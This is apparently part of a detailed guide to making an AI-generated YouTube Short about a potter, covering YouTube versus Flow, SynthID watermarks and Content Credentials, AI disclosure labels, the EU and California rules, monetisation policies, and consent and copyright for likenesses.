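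The maker should look for the feature by name in the AI playground, run one test with all three pictures, and check the clip's length and sound. If the button is missing, the likely reasons are the maker's country or language setting, an old version of the app, or a gradual release.

### Making the potter's Short in YouTube or Flow

Both routes lead to the same Shorts feed, but they suit different makers.

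| | Made wholly in YouTube | Made in Flow and uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free | A limited free allowance, or a subscription |
| Resolution | Probably 480p | 720p, with larger sizes for subscribers in the summer |
| Clips for 32 seconds | 4 | 3 with 15-second clips, otherwise 4 |
| Fixing a detail | Usually generate the clip again | Edit the existing clip with Omni |
| Publishing | In the same app | Download the video, then upload it |

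Making clips in YouTube is cheaper than in Flow, especially when many clips fail. If the maker accepts one clip in four, getting four good clips takes 16 attempts on average. YouTube doesn't charge for any of them or state a daily limit, although it may restrict heavy use. In Flow, 16 attempts at the summer price would take 400 credits, which is eight days of the free allowance in August, or 40% of a month's credits on the AI Pro plan. That plan cost 21.99 euros a month in January.

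Flow should give a better picture. Viewers may not notice the difference when the potter's hands fill the screen, but in a medium shot 480p leaves few pixels for her face. Flow also runs Omni 1.2. Oberoi reported that Google promises the model will produce more natural speech and follow reference images more closely. These are only promises, but public voters have already preferred an earlier Omni model to Veo 3.1.

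Flow has an even clearer advantage in control, because the maker can correct a wrong apron pocket there without losing a good performance, and its longer clips mean fewer cuts.

YouTube is probably faster for a single clip because the maker can do everything on the phone. For the whole potter video, avoiding downloads and uploads saves little time compared with the time spent on failed attempts.

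A maker can combine the two routes by generating the clips in Flow, saving them to a phone and joining them in YouTube Create, which has captions, music and more than 40 transitions. The app exports everything at 30 frames per second, according to PPC Land, but Veo makes video at 24. The app therefore has to add six frames every second, which could make the slow camera movement in clip 4 look slightly uneven. If it does, the maker can instead join the clips in another editor at 24 frames per second and upload the finished file.

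For the potter's Short, Flow is the better choice if the maker has a subscription or can wait for free credits, because the story needs the same face, voice and vase across several cuts. YouTube's own tools are better for someone who needs a clip today, can't pay, or wants eight seconds of generated video to go with phone footage. The maker can also use them to test for free whether the three reference images work together before spending credits in Flow, though a different model may make different mistakes.

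## Labels, watermarks and checking where a clip came from

The finished potter video looks like camera footage, so viewers need a way to learn that nobody filmed it. Google hides a watermark in the clip, and some files also carry a signed record of their origin. Viewers can't see either without a checking tool, so the maker often has to add a label too.

| Mark | Who adds it | Where it is | How it can disappear |
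|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | Google | In the picture and sound | Heavy alteration or deliberate removal |
| Content Credentials | The app that makes or edits the file | In data attached to the file | A screenshot, a file conversion or an upload |
| Visible Gemini watermark | The Gemini app | On the picture | The user switches it off |
| YouTube's AI label | The maker or YouTube | On the Short or in its description | Someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere |

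Google made the visible watermark optional in August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. Users can't turn it off in countries that require a visible mark, according to the Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026) in *谷歌撤下最后一道护栏*. Elsewhere, a clip from the Gemini app can now look unmarked.

### How SynthID hides a signal

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's method for watermarking images, which uses two neural networks. The encoder adds the watermark by very slightly changing the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain the watermark, without needing the original picture or the prompt.

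Engineers train the two networks together to make this total as small as possible:

error = missed marks + false alarms, with visible change ≤ a fixed limit

During training, software randomly alters the pictures before the decoder receives them, for example by compressing or recolouring them, so the encoder learns to hide a signal that survives such changes. Letting the encoder change the pictures more would make the mark stronger but easier to see.

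The mark can also carry a short message, such as a code for the model or company that made the picture. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits. Longer messages are harder to recover from a damaged picture.

Google adds the mark after generation, so the same method works for Veo, Omni and Nano Banana. The encoder also fits the mark to each picture, which makes it harder to copy the mark to another picture.

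Engineers choose a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. In their tests, Gowal and colleagues set the threshold so that one unmarked picture in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm. A service that checked a million unmarked pictures at that setting would wrongly flag about 1,000. The system can also decline to answer when the score is unclear.

Google watermarks every frame of a video, according to Google DeepMind (2024), so a clip of a potter trimmed to two seconds still carries the mark in its remaining frames. *SKeDA* (2026), a paper on video watermarks, describes the usual way to read such a mark, which is to extract it from each frame and average the results. Averaging over the 192 frames of an eight-second clip would reduce random errors by a factor of about 14 (√192) if the errors were independent, but the real gain is smaller because compression damages neighbouring frames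 in similar ways. Google may combine the frames differently.

### How well the watermark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration and compared it with seven other watermarks. The table shows how often each detector found the mark under the strongest alterations.

| Alteration | SynthID | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 100% |
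| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several changes combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 kinds | 99.72% | 83.37% |

The rival that scored 100% for loss of quality, StegaStamp, also left the most visible faults in the pictures.

These results are impressive, but Google tested its own product and used still images. Video compression is a harder problem because it discards fine detail and stores only the changes between many frames. *COVER* (2026) treats compression as the main threat to video watermarks. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says only that SynthID will "usually" survive resizing, recolouring and compression, and that many alterations together can defeat it.

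There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, SynthID exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had screenshotted and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. One success doesn't show how often the watermark survives, since images that lose it rarely make the news. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) was similarly favourable that month but warned that the watermark doesn't solve misinformation.

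Filming a screen with a phone probably makes the watermark harder to detect than taking a screenshot does, because it adds blur, tilt, reflections and new compression all at once. In Google's own test, SynthID performed worst on combined changes.

Deliberate removal is harder still to prevent. An attacker can use another generative model to redraw the picture, which may erase the watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive instead. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that internet users have already built tools that they say remove SynthID.

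Someone could also try to discredit a genuine video by adding a forged Google watermark to it, so even a positive result isn't absolute proof.

### How Content Credentials differ

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An app that supports the standard attaches a record to the file. The record can list the company that makes the app, the edits and any use of AI.

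The company signs this record cryptographically. Its software calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches and the checker reports an error.

Content Credentials can reveal more than a watermark can. For example, they can show that an editor joined a real photograph to a generated one. Cameras can also attach them to ordinary photographs. But they are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and most large social platforms strip some or all of this data when users upload a file, according to 科技小蘑菇.

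OpenAI uses both a watermark and a record for its images (InfoQ, 2026) because the record can hold details that don't fit in the watermark, and the watermark can survive if the record is lost.

Files from the Gemini app carry SynthID and Content Credentials even when the user turns off the visible mark, according to Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026). It is less clear which of Google's other video tools attach Content Credentials. In January, Wong promised SynthID in videos from all of Google's tools but didn't mention Content Credentials. Anyone using Flow, Google Vids or the API can find out by checking an unedited download in Gemini. The maker should check before joining the potter clips, because editing software that doesn't support Content Credentials may drop them.

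### Checking a video in the Gemini app

Google added video checking to the Gemini app in December 2025. On a computer, it works like this:

1. Open Gemini's website and sign in.
2. Click "Add files" and choose a video from the computer, Google Photos or Google Drive.
3. Ask "Was this video created or edited by Google AI?"
4. Read which parts of the picture or sound contain SynthID, and open the Content Credentials summary if there is one.

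Gemini checks one file at a time, up to 100 MB and shorter than 90 seconds. Google allows about ten video checks in any 24 hours, totaling up to five minutes of video. The 32-second potter video is short enough, and its maker could check it nine times a day. The file would exceed 100 MB only if its bitrate were above 25 megabits per second, which is possible in 4K. Users can check Content Credentials on the website and on Android, and Google promises to add this to the iPhone app.

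Gemini checks the picture and the sound separately. If the maker records new speech for the potter, Gemini might find SynthID in the picture but not in that part of the soundtrack.

According to Google, Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer. Users should therefore look for a clear statement that it did or didn't find SynthID, because a remark that the hands look odd, for example, comes from that reasoning and not from the watermark check.

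### What the answer proves

A positive answer means Google's AI probably made or edited at least part of the video. If someone films a real potter and uses Omni to turn her green apron blue, Gemini may find SynthID even though the potter and her workshop are real.

A negative answer doesn't show that a video is real, because someone could have made it with Kling or Seedance, which don't add Google's watermark. Google's AI could also have made or edited the video, since alterations can stop the watermark from being detected. Google acknowledges this on its help page, but tells users on the same page that a missing watermark means its AI didn't make or edit the video.

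Gemini also misses some videos that contain SynthID. OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies have adopted the watermark, but Google's help page says Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools. SynthID Detector, a separate tool that Google opened to everyone on 7 October 2026, also detects watermarks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that Apple's models would follow "soon".

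Content Credentials can partly fill this gap because they may name another company's AI tool. Their absence proves nothing either, since they are easily lost.

### What creators must declare on YouTube

YouTube doesn't rely on watermarks alone. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare AI content that does any of the following:

- makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't
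- alters footage of a real event or place
- shows a realistic scene that never happened
- provides music that is the main focus of the video

The potter video shows a realistic scene that never happened, so the maker has to declare it even if the potter is invented. When uploading the video in YouTube Studio, the maker opens the Attributes section and taps "Yes" under "AI use".

Creators don't have to declare unrealistic content, such as a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. They also don't have to declare small changes that don't mislead viewers about what happened, including beauty filters, colour correction and upscaling. The same applies to using AI to write a script, make a thumbnail or clone their own voice for a voiceover.

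So a creator who films a real potter and upscales the footage doesn't have to disclose anything. They would have to disclose an extra generated shot of her taking a vase from a shelf, because that never happened.

If a creator repeatedly fails to declare AI content, YouTube can add the label itself, remove videos or suspend the creator from its partner programme. A label alone doesn't affect recommendations or eligibility to earn money, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

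### Labels that YouTube adds itself

YouTube can label a video automatically if the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, if the file contains C2PA data, or if its systems detect AI content. Creators can usually remove a mistaken label by changing their answer to "No" in YouTube Studio. They can't remove a label if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or if YouTube added the label after a manual review.

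Labels based on C2PA data are also permanent, but YouTube describes the rule in two ways. Its May announcement limited permanent labels to files whose data shows they are fully AI-generated. The help page mentions only "content containing C2PA metadata", which, read literally, would also cover real video from a camera that attaches Content Credentials. The May wording is probably closer to how YouTube applies the rule, since labelling real footage as AI would defeat the label's purpose.

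A video of a potter made with the Shorts camera should therefore get a permanent label. If the maker generates it in Flow instead, YouTube may detect that it is AI-generated, but the maker still has to declare that.

### What changed in 2026

When YouTube introduced the rule in 2024, it put most labels in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. It put a more prominent label on videos about sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance, according to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*.

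In May 2026, YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content onto the video for Shorts and directly below the player for longer videos. Labels for animated or unrealistic content stayed in the description. YouTube also began automatically labelling videos when its systems detect significant realistic AI content that the creator hasn't declared.

The rule has become slightly broader. An earlier version, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, listed the same requirements for people, events and scenes but didn't list AI-generated music separately.

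### Whether viewers notice the labels

YouTube justified the new position by citing what it had learned about which disclosures people find useful. It gave no figures for how many viewers noticed the old label or notice the new one.

More people will very probably see a label on the Short than one hidden in the description. But the buttons, the description and the video itself also draw viewers' attention, and someone who sees the label may not take it in. A good test would show one group the potter video with the label and another group the same video without it, then ask both whether the woman was real.

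If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI videos, they may trust an unlabelled video more than they should.

### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires "providers", such as Google, to put a machine-readable mark in generated video, and "deployers", who use the AI, to label deepfakes for viewers. The Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

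Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed part of it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP, a privacy organisation. The law gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market before 2 August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The duty to label deepfakes was not delayed.

The marking duty has applied to Veo 3.1 since 2 December, when the extension for systems on the market before August ended. Newer systems had to comply from the start, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Google released Omni 1.1 and 1.2 after 2 August, so they had no extra time if they count as new systems. This makes little practical difference because Google was already using SynthID.

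Google also signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). The code generally calls for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), which fits Google's use of both a watermark and Content Credentials. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

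A professional video maker mainly needs to know whether a clip counts as a deepfake. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July define a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, sound recording or video that people could mistake for genuine because it resembles a real person, place, event, object or other entity. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that authorities should consider how strong the resemblance is and what the likely audience expects. The threshold for counting as a deepfake is lower if that audience includes children or vulnerable people.

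A deepfake needs a clear label from the moment viewers first see or hear it, and a hidden watermark isn't enough. The rule is lighter for obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, which can carry a label that doesn't spoil the viewing. The Commission interprets this exception strictly, so the ordinary rule applies to a video that is both informative and creative. Clips generated before 2 August 2026 don't need new labels.

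### California's AI Transparency Act

California's own law took effect on 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from 1 January. It covers companies whose generative AI systems are available in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users, a number Google is well above.

These companies must offer a free tool for checking whether their AI made or altered an image, video or sound file, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Google's checking tools appear to serve this purpose. The companies must also put a hidden mark in every file and let users add a visible one, according to RFID Journal's *California's AI Verification Law Takes Effect in January 2026* (2025).

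From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will also have duties, including checking content for data about its origin. That should make Content Credentials more useful to viewers, although platforms can read them only if they are still in the file when it is uploaded.

### If the potter seems to be a real person

If the maker presents the potter as a craftswoman with a workshop in Yorkshire, they have to declare the video on YouTube whether or not the potter is real. If she is real, the maker also needs to consider YouTube's impersonation rules.

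Under EU law, a realistic video of a real woman saying words she never said is very probably a deepfake, and a professional maker has to label it for viewers in the EU. A video of an invented woman may fall outside the definition, but it could still count as a deepfake if the workshop photograph shows a real place. The resemblance doesn't have to be exact, according to Mondaq's account of the draft guidelines.

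It is safest to put "AI-generated video" on the screen from the first frame, away from the buttons. YouTube's label may be enough, but it won't appear if someone downloads the video and shares it elsewhere.

### If the potter is a cartoon

The maker doesn't have to declare an obviously animated version on YouTube unless the video's main focus is AI-generated music. If they used YouTube's own tools, a label may still appear in the expanded description.

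The cartoon is unlikely to count as a deepfake in the EU, since few viewers would mistake it for real footage. Google still has to mark the file, but a very simple drawing may not have enough detail to hold a SynthID watermark, and Gemini may then be unable to tell whether Google's AI made it.

### If the maker uses Flow and uploads elsewhere

A realistic potter video from Flow should carry a SynthID watermark wherever the maker posts it, though the platform may not check for it. Any Content Credentials may disappear during editing or upload. YouTube's rule and labels don't apply on other sites, so the maker has to follow each platform's AI rules.

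The EU's deepfake rule doesn't depend on the platform, so a professional who posts the clip on a company website for European customers may have to label it even if the website has no AI setting. Text in the video is more reliable than a caption, which can be lost when people share the clip.

The maker should also keep the original Flow downloads and the prompts. If someone later questions where the video came from, the downloads are more likely than the uploaded copy to have an intact watermark and any Content Credentials that Flow attached.

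## YouTube's rules on mass-produced video and real people

A correctly labelled Short must still follow YouTube's other rules. YouTube can stop paying a channel for repetitive video and can remove a Short that copies a real person or someone else's work. In exceptional cases it closes the channel.

### What YouTube won't pay for

Creators in the YouTube Partner Program earn a share of advertising and subscription revenue, and must follow extra rules called the channel monetisation policies. Four of these matter most for AI video.

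| Rule | What YouTube won't pay for | How the potter's maker could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive content | Videos that seem to come from one template | Posting 30 Shorts in which she promises a tall vase and then shows it |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting content | Shock, emotional manipulation or unrelated AI clips joined together | Posting one exploding kiln after another, with no story |
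| AI personas on sensitive topics | Invented experts who give advice on subjects such as health, law, money or politics | Having her recommend clay as a cure for arthritis |
| Reused content | Other people's material with little added | Copying clips from another pottery channel |

One Short about the potter carries little risk. YouTube's examples of acceptable content include using AI "to visualize a unique character and narrative you invented", which fits the potter video well. The video also has a simple story, and YouTube objects to AI clips without one.

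A series needs more care, because a channel that changes only the colour of the vase each week will look as if it came from a template. YouTube's reviewers can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions. The maker can reuse the same reference images of the potter in every episode as long as each episode has its own story, such as a crack in the kiln or a customer who hates the glaze.

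YouTube reworded its rules on mass-produced video in July 2026. In January, when Ingredients to Video reached Shorts, YouTube called such video "inauthentic content". The earlier wording let a channel earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. YouTube has since dropped that sentence and now expects each video to offer creative, educational or other value.

Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying "This is not a new policy", while TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) describes the same update as a tightening. YouTube's reviewers may already have applied the stricter standard. But a creator who relied on the January wording could now fail the published test with videos that differ from each other but offer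 little else.

YouTube can withhold earnings, delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates, or suspend a channel from the programme. A suspension can cover the whole channel, including videos that follow the rules. These penalties matter little to someone who makes one Short for fun, because a channel that earns nothing from YouTube has no earnings to lose and its videos can stay up.

### How many channels YouTube has closed

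Kapwing, a video-editing software company, has tracked what it calls AI slop, meaning careless, low-quality AI video. By late January 2026, 11 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared and another five were empty, according to Net Influencer. Together, these 16 channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Tubefilter (2026), also citing Kapwing, put the number of affected channels at 18 or more and noted that AI slop was still common on YouTube.

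Kapwing estimated that the 16 channels earned $9.8 million a year. That is about $2 per 1,000 views, which is probably too high for channels that mainly post Shorts, since short videos usually earn much less per view than long ones. Kapwing took its figures from Social Blade, a site that estimates income from view counts, not from records of what YouTube paid.

Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* reports a much larger number from a paper by Google researchers, whose system closed 130,000 channels in six months. The system looks for groups of accounts that seem to share the same software or origin, then checks whether their videos follow the same script. If enough of them do, it closes the whole group. Google hasn't confirmed that YouTube uses this system, so the figure may not describe normal enforcement.

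The researchers report that fewer than 1% of the closures were later overturned. Fstoppers points out that 1% of the 50,000 groups would still be 500 groups. At an average of 2.6 channels per group, that is about 1,300 channels, not counting those whose owners never appealed. An agency that posts similar Shorts on a fixed schedule for 20 pottery shops could look a lot like a spam network to such a system, but one potter with one channel is unlikely to.

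*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that YouTube was also testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. Creators who make their own videos without showing their faces said that the crackdown was hurting them too. A real potter who films only her hands could have the same problem.

### Whether the update filled Shorts with AI video

On the day of the January update, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind updates Veo 3.1 with reference image function* predicted "even more AI-generated content flooding YouTube, especially in the Shorts format". The worry is reasonable because the update gave creators a free way to make vertical clips with a recurring character, and many low-quality channels depend on such characters. But creators could already mass-produce this kind of video before the update. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic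 monkey in human situations, had more than 500 videos and 2.07 billion views by October 2025.

The most frequently cited figure comes from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. Kapwing created a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 Shorts in the feed. It counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 "brainrot" videos (33%). Kapwing defines brainrot as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video, often made with AI. The first 16 Shorts included neither kind.

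Kapwing doesn't make clear exactly what the 21% covers. It defines AI slop as careless content distributed to collect views and subscribers or to influence political opinion, but it describes the 104 videos only as "AI-generated". It doesn't explain how the researchers recognised AI video or whether they would have counted a well-made clip. They may have missed some realistic ones.

If the 500 Shorts had been a random selection, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 24%. But they all came from one account's feed in one place, and YouTube may have chosen later videos based on what the account had already watched. Another new account could easily have had a very different feed.

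PPC Land gives the study's publication date as 28 November 2024, almost a year before Kapwing collected the data in October 2025. It also describes the 104 AI videos as "additional" to the 165 brainrot videos, which would put their combined share at 54%. Kapwing doesn't say that the two groups are separate, and some videos probably belong to both.

Since Kapwing finished three months before the January update, its study can serve only as a rough starting point for measuring the update's effect.

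The New York Times later reviewed more than 1,000 videos over several weeks, and The Star reprinted its report as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). Reporters watched videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They checked for visual errors and YouTube's labels, and used an AI detector. In one session, after a CoComelon nursery rhyme, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated pictures.

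These figures don't show that AI video's share of Shorts rose from 21% to 40%. Kapwing's 21% comes from a new account with no viewing history, while the Times's 40% comes from a single session of children's videos. The Times doesn't give an average for all its sessions or identify the models behind the videos, so it's unclear whether any came from Veo.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes another group of channels. Most of their videos had synthetic voiceovers, and five channels used AI-generated newsreaders. Some descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits, a sign that nobody had read them before publishing. The view count shows that such videos have an audience, but not what share of Shorts they make up or how many creators used Veo.

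Measuring Veo's share would require checking a large sample of Shorts for SynthID. Google could do this easily because it owns YouTube. An outsider would need about 50 days to check a sample as large as Kapwing's at the Gemini app's daily limit. Even then, a video that tested positive might have been made with Omni instead of Veo. The Decoder's prediction is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that the update caused a rise.

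### Mohan's case for AI video

In a remark to Wired that Kapwing quotes, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, argued that a video that is 75% AI-generated is in itself no better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated. He cares about whether a person used the tools in an original way. He compared generative AI to the synthesiser, which changed how people made music but didn't replace musicians.

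In his letter for 2026, YouTube's chief executive listed "managing AI slop" among the company's priorities but also warned against judging new kinds of video too early. His examples were ASMR, in which people make soft, relaxing sounds, and watching others play video games. Both once seemed odd and are now hugely popular. In July, Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said in a company video cited by TechRepublic that AI lets people make many good videos quickly but also lets them make many near-identical ones.

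This is a sound argument against banning AI video, and it fits the Partner Program rules. A 32-second story that someone has planned, tested and corrected takes more thought than much of what people film on their phones. But originality is hard to judge on a site that receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to a July figure from Tubefilter. YouTube has to rely partly on signs such as repeated scripts, so it can mistakenly flag honest creators.

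Withholding payments also works only on people who want money from YouTube. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel on Kapwing's list, appeared to link to an online shop that pays for referrals, and a political campaign may want only views. To limit these channels, YouTube has to recommend their videos less often or remove them.

In December 2026, YouTube departed from Mohan's principle when it began excluding fully AI-generated songs from subscription revenue, however original their prompts were. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, justified this by saying that subscription money should go to the people who make music. According to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, these songs can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI for part of their work keep their subscription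 payments. The change covers only music, so it doesn't affect the potter's Short, but it shows that YouTube is willing to pay less for something because AI made all of it.

### Stricter standards for children's videos

YouTube has additional rules for channels aimed at children. It can suspend these channels from the Partner Program for focusing on low-quality videos, including ones that are hard to follow or are presented as educational but aren't. After the Times sent it five AI channels as examples, YouTube suspended all five from the Partner Program and blocked them from the YouTube Kids app. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the app.

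Campaigners want YouTube to do more about AI slop for children, and Fortune (2026) reported in April on their open letter to YouTube and Google. YouTube replied that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids, but gave no date. If the maker turns the potter into a cartoon that teaches colours, the vase should be the colour she names.

### Putting a real person in a clip

Ingredients to Video can put someone's face in a clip using only one clear photograph. A potter could use it to appear in her own Short, but someone else could use it to show her saying something she never said.

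Google's tools block some of these attempts. In its guide to AI tools for Shorts, YouTube says it may block prompts that break its rules or touch on sensitive topics. It also says its safeguards make mistakes, so a clip can get through them and still break the rules. YouTube holds creators responsible for whatever they publish, even if its own tool made it.

YouTube's clearest statement on consent is in its instructions for the "Make me move" tool, which allow users to upload a photo of someone else only with that person's permission. The same rule is a sensible minimum for reference images, because a filter can't detect whether the person pictured agreed to be in the video.

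Written permission is best, and it should cover more than the photograph. The potter may be happy to appear at her wheel but object to an invented Yorkshire accent or a line that promotes a particular brand of clay. She should know what she will appear to say in the clip, where the maker will post it and whether other people can alter it. Showing her the finished Short before publishing avoids most disputes.

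### How a person can get a copy removed

YouTube offers likeness detection to help creators find AI copies of themselves. Digital Watch's *YouTube’s 2026 strategy places AI at the heart of moderation and monetisation* compares it to Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of music and films. After a creator signs up and verifies their identity, the software scans new uploads for their face. The creator reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them.

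In May 2026, YouTube began extending the tool to all creators aged 18 and over. A potter who has never opened a YouTube account probably can't use it. She can still ask for the removal of a deepfake through YouTube's privacy request process, according to TechRadar's *YouTube can spot those AI-produced faces and music tracks*, but she first has to find the video or have a friend recognise her in it.

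Her voice has less protection. On 4 December, YouTube began releasing a tool that detects AI copies of participating artists' voices, but Diab says it covers singing. The potter speaks only two short lines, and both tools might miss a clip that copied her voice but not her face.

A person's likeness is distinct from copyright, and the United States had no federal framework for it in September 2025, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). YouTube supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would require platforms to act quickly on requests to remove AI copies of people. Mohan repeated that support in January 2026.

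### Opting out of AI remixes

A potter who agreed to one video may not want strangers to make new ones from it. YouTube's suggestions for Omni remixes include adding yourself next to a favourite creator. Someone could move the potter to a different workshop, or add themselves beside her and pretend to be her apprentice.

Eligible Shorts are open to visual remixing unless the creator opts out, which they can do at any time. The choice belongs to the creator who uploaded the Short, not to the person who appears in it. If the maker and the potter are different people, they should agree on the setting before publishing.

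The opt-out stops people from using YouTube's remix tool on a Short, but they can still record the Short from a screen and upload the recording to another company's video model. YouTube adds a watermark and a link to the original when someone uses its tool. A copy made elsewhere may have neither, which makes it harder for the potter to find.

### Misuse that led to action

The best-documented cases of misuse involve AI video in general. In December 2025, YouTube closed two channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, that used AI to make fake film trailers. OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025) reports that the channels had more than a billion views, misled millions of people and infringed intellectual property rights. These channels, like the war channels and the children's videos, show how people misuse AI video, but they aren't evidence that Veo is worse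 than its rivals or that the January update made misuse more common.

YouTube responded late in these cases. The trailer channels had already built a huge audience, and YouTube acted on the five children's channels only after a newspaper sent it their names. When a private person finds a fake video of herself, YouTube may not know about it yet.

### Copyright in reference images

Veo is meant to copy what a reference image shows, so anyone who uses a picture of a famous cartoon character or another company's product may need permission from whoever owns the character or design. A newly generated clip can still copy a protected character. Cuentos Facinantes, one of the large channels that vanished in early 2026, published Dragon Ball videos, though neither Kapwing nor Tubefilter gives copyright as the reason it disappeared.

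The copyright in a portrait usually belongs to the photographer, not to the person in it. If a local newspaper took the best picture of the potter, the video's maker needs the potter's permission to use her face and the newspaper's permission to use the photograph. Taking a new portrait is usually easier.

YouTube applies its reused content rule separately from copyright, so a channel full of other people's clips can lose its earnings even if every owner gave permission. The creator has to add something substantial, such as a new story or commentary.

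Creators also have a dispute with AI companies over training data. TechRadar notes that some have seen their videos used to train AI models without permission. Choosing different reference images doesn't settle that dispute, because it is about how companies build their models.

### Checks before publishing the potter's Short

1. If the potter is real, get her written permission for her face, her voice and both spoken lines, then show her the finished video.
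2. If she is invented, search the web for images that look like her portrait. An image model can produce a face very close to a real person's.
3. Confirm who took each of the three reference photographs and whether the maker may use them.
4. Pause each clip and look for logos, posters or distinctive pots on the shelves. Veo can add things that weren't in the workshop photograph.
5. Listen for advice. "This one is going to be tall" is harmless, but an invented expert who tells viewers that a glaze is safe to eat from is giving health advice.
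6. Compare the plot with the channel's last few Shorts. If one sentence describes them all, change the story before making another.
7. If the Short advertises real vases, show a photograph of one. Customers can't buy the vase that Veo invented.
8. Choose the remix setting, answer YouTube's question about AI use, and keep the permissions with the original files.
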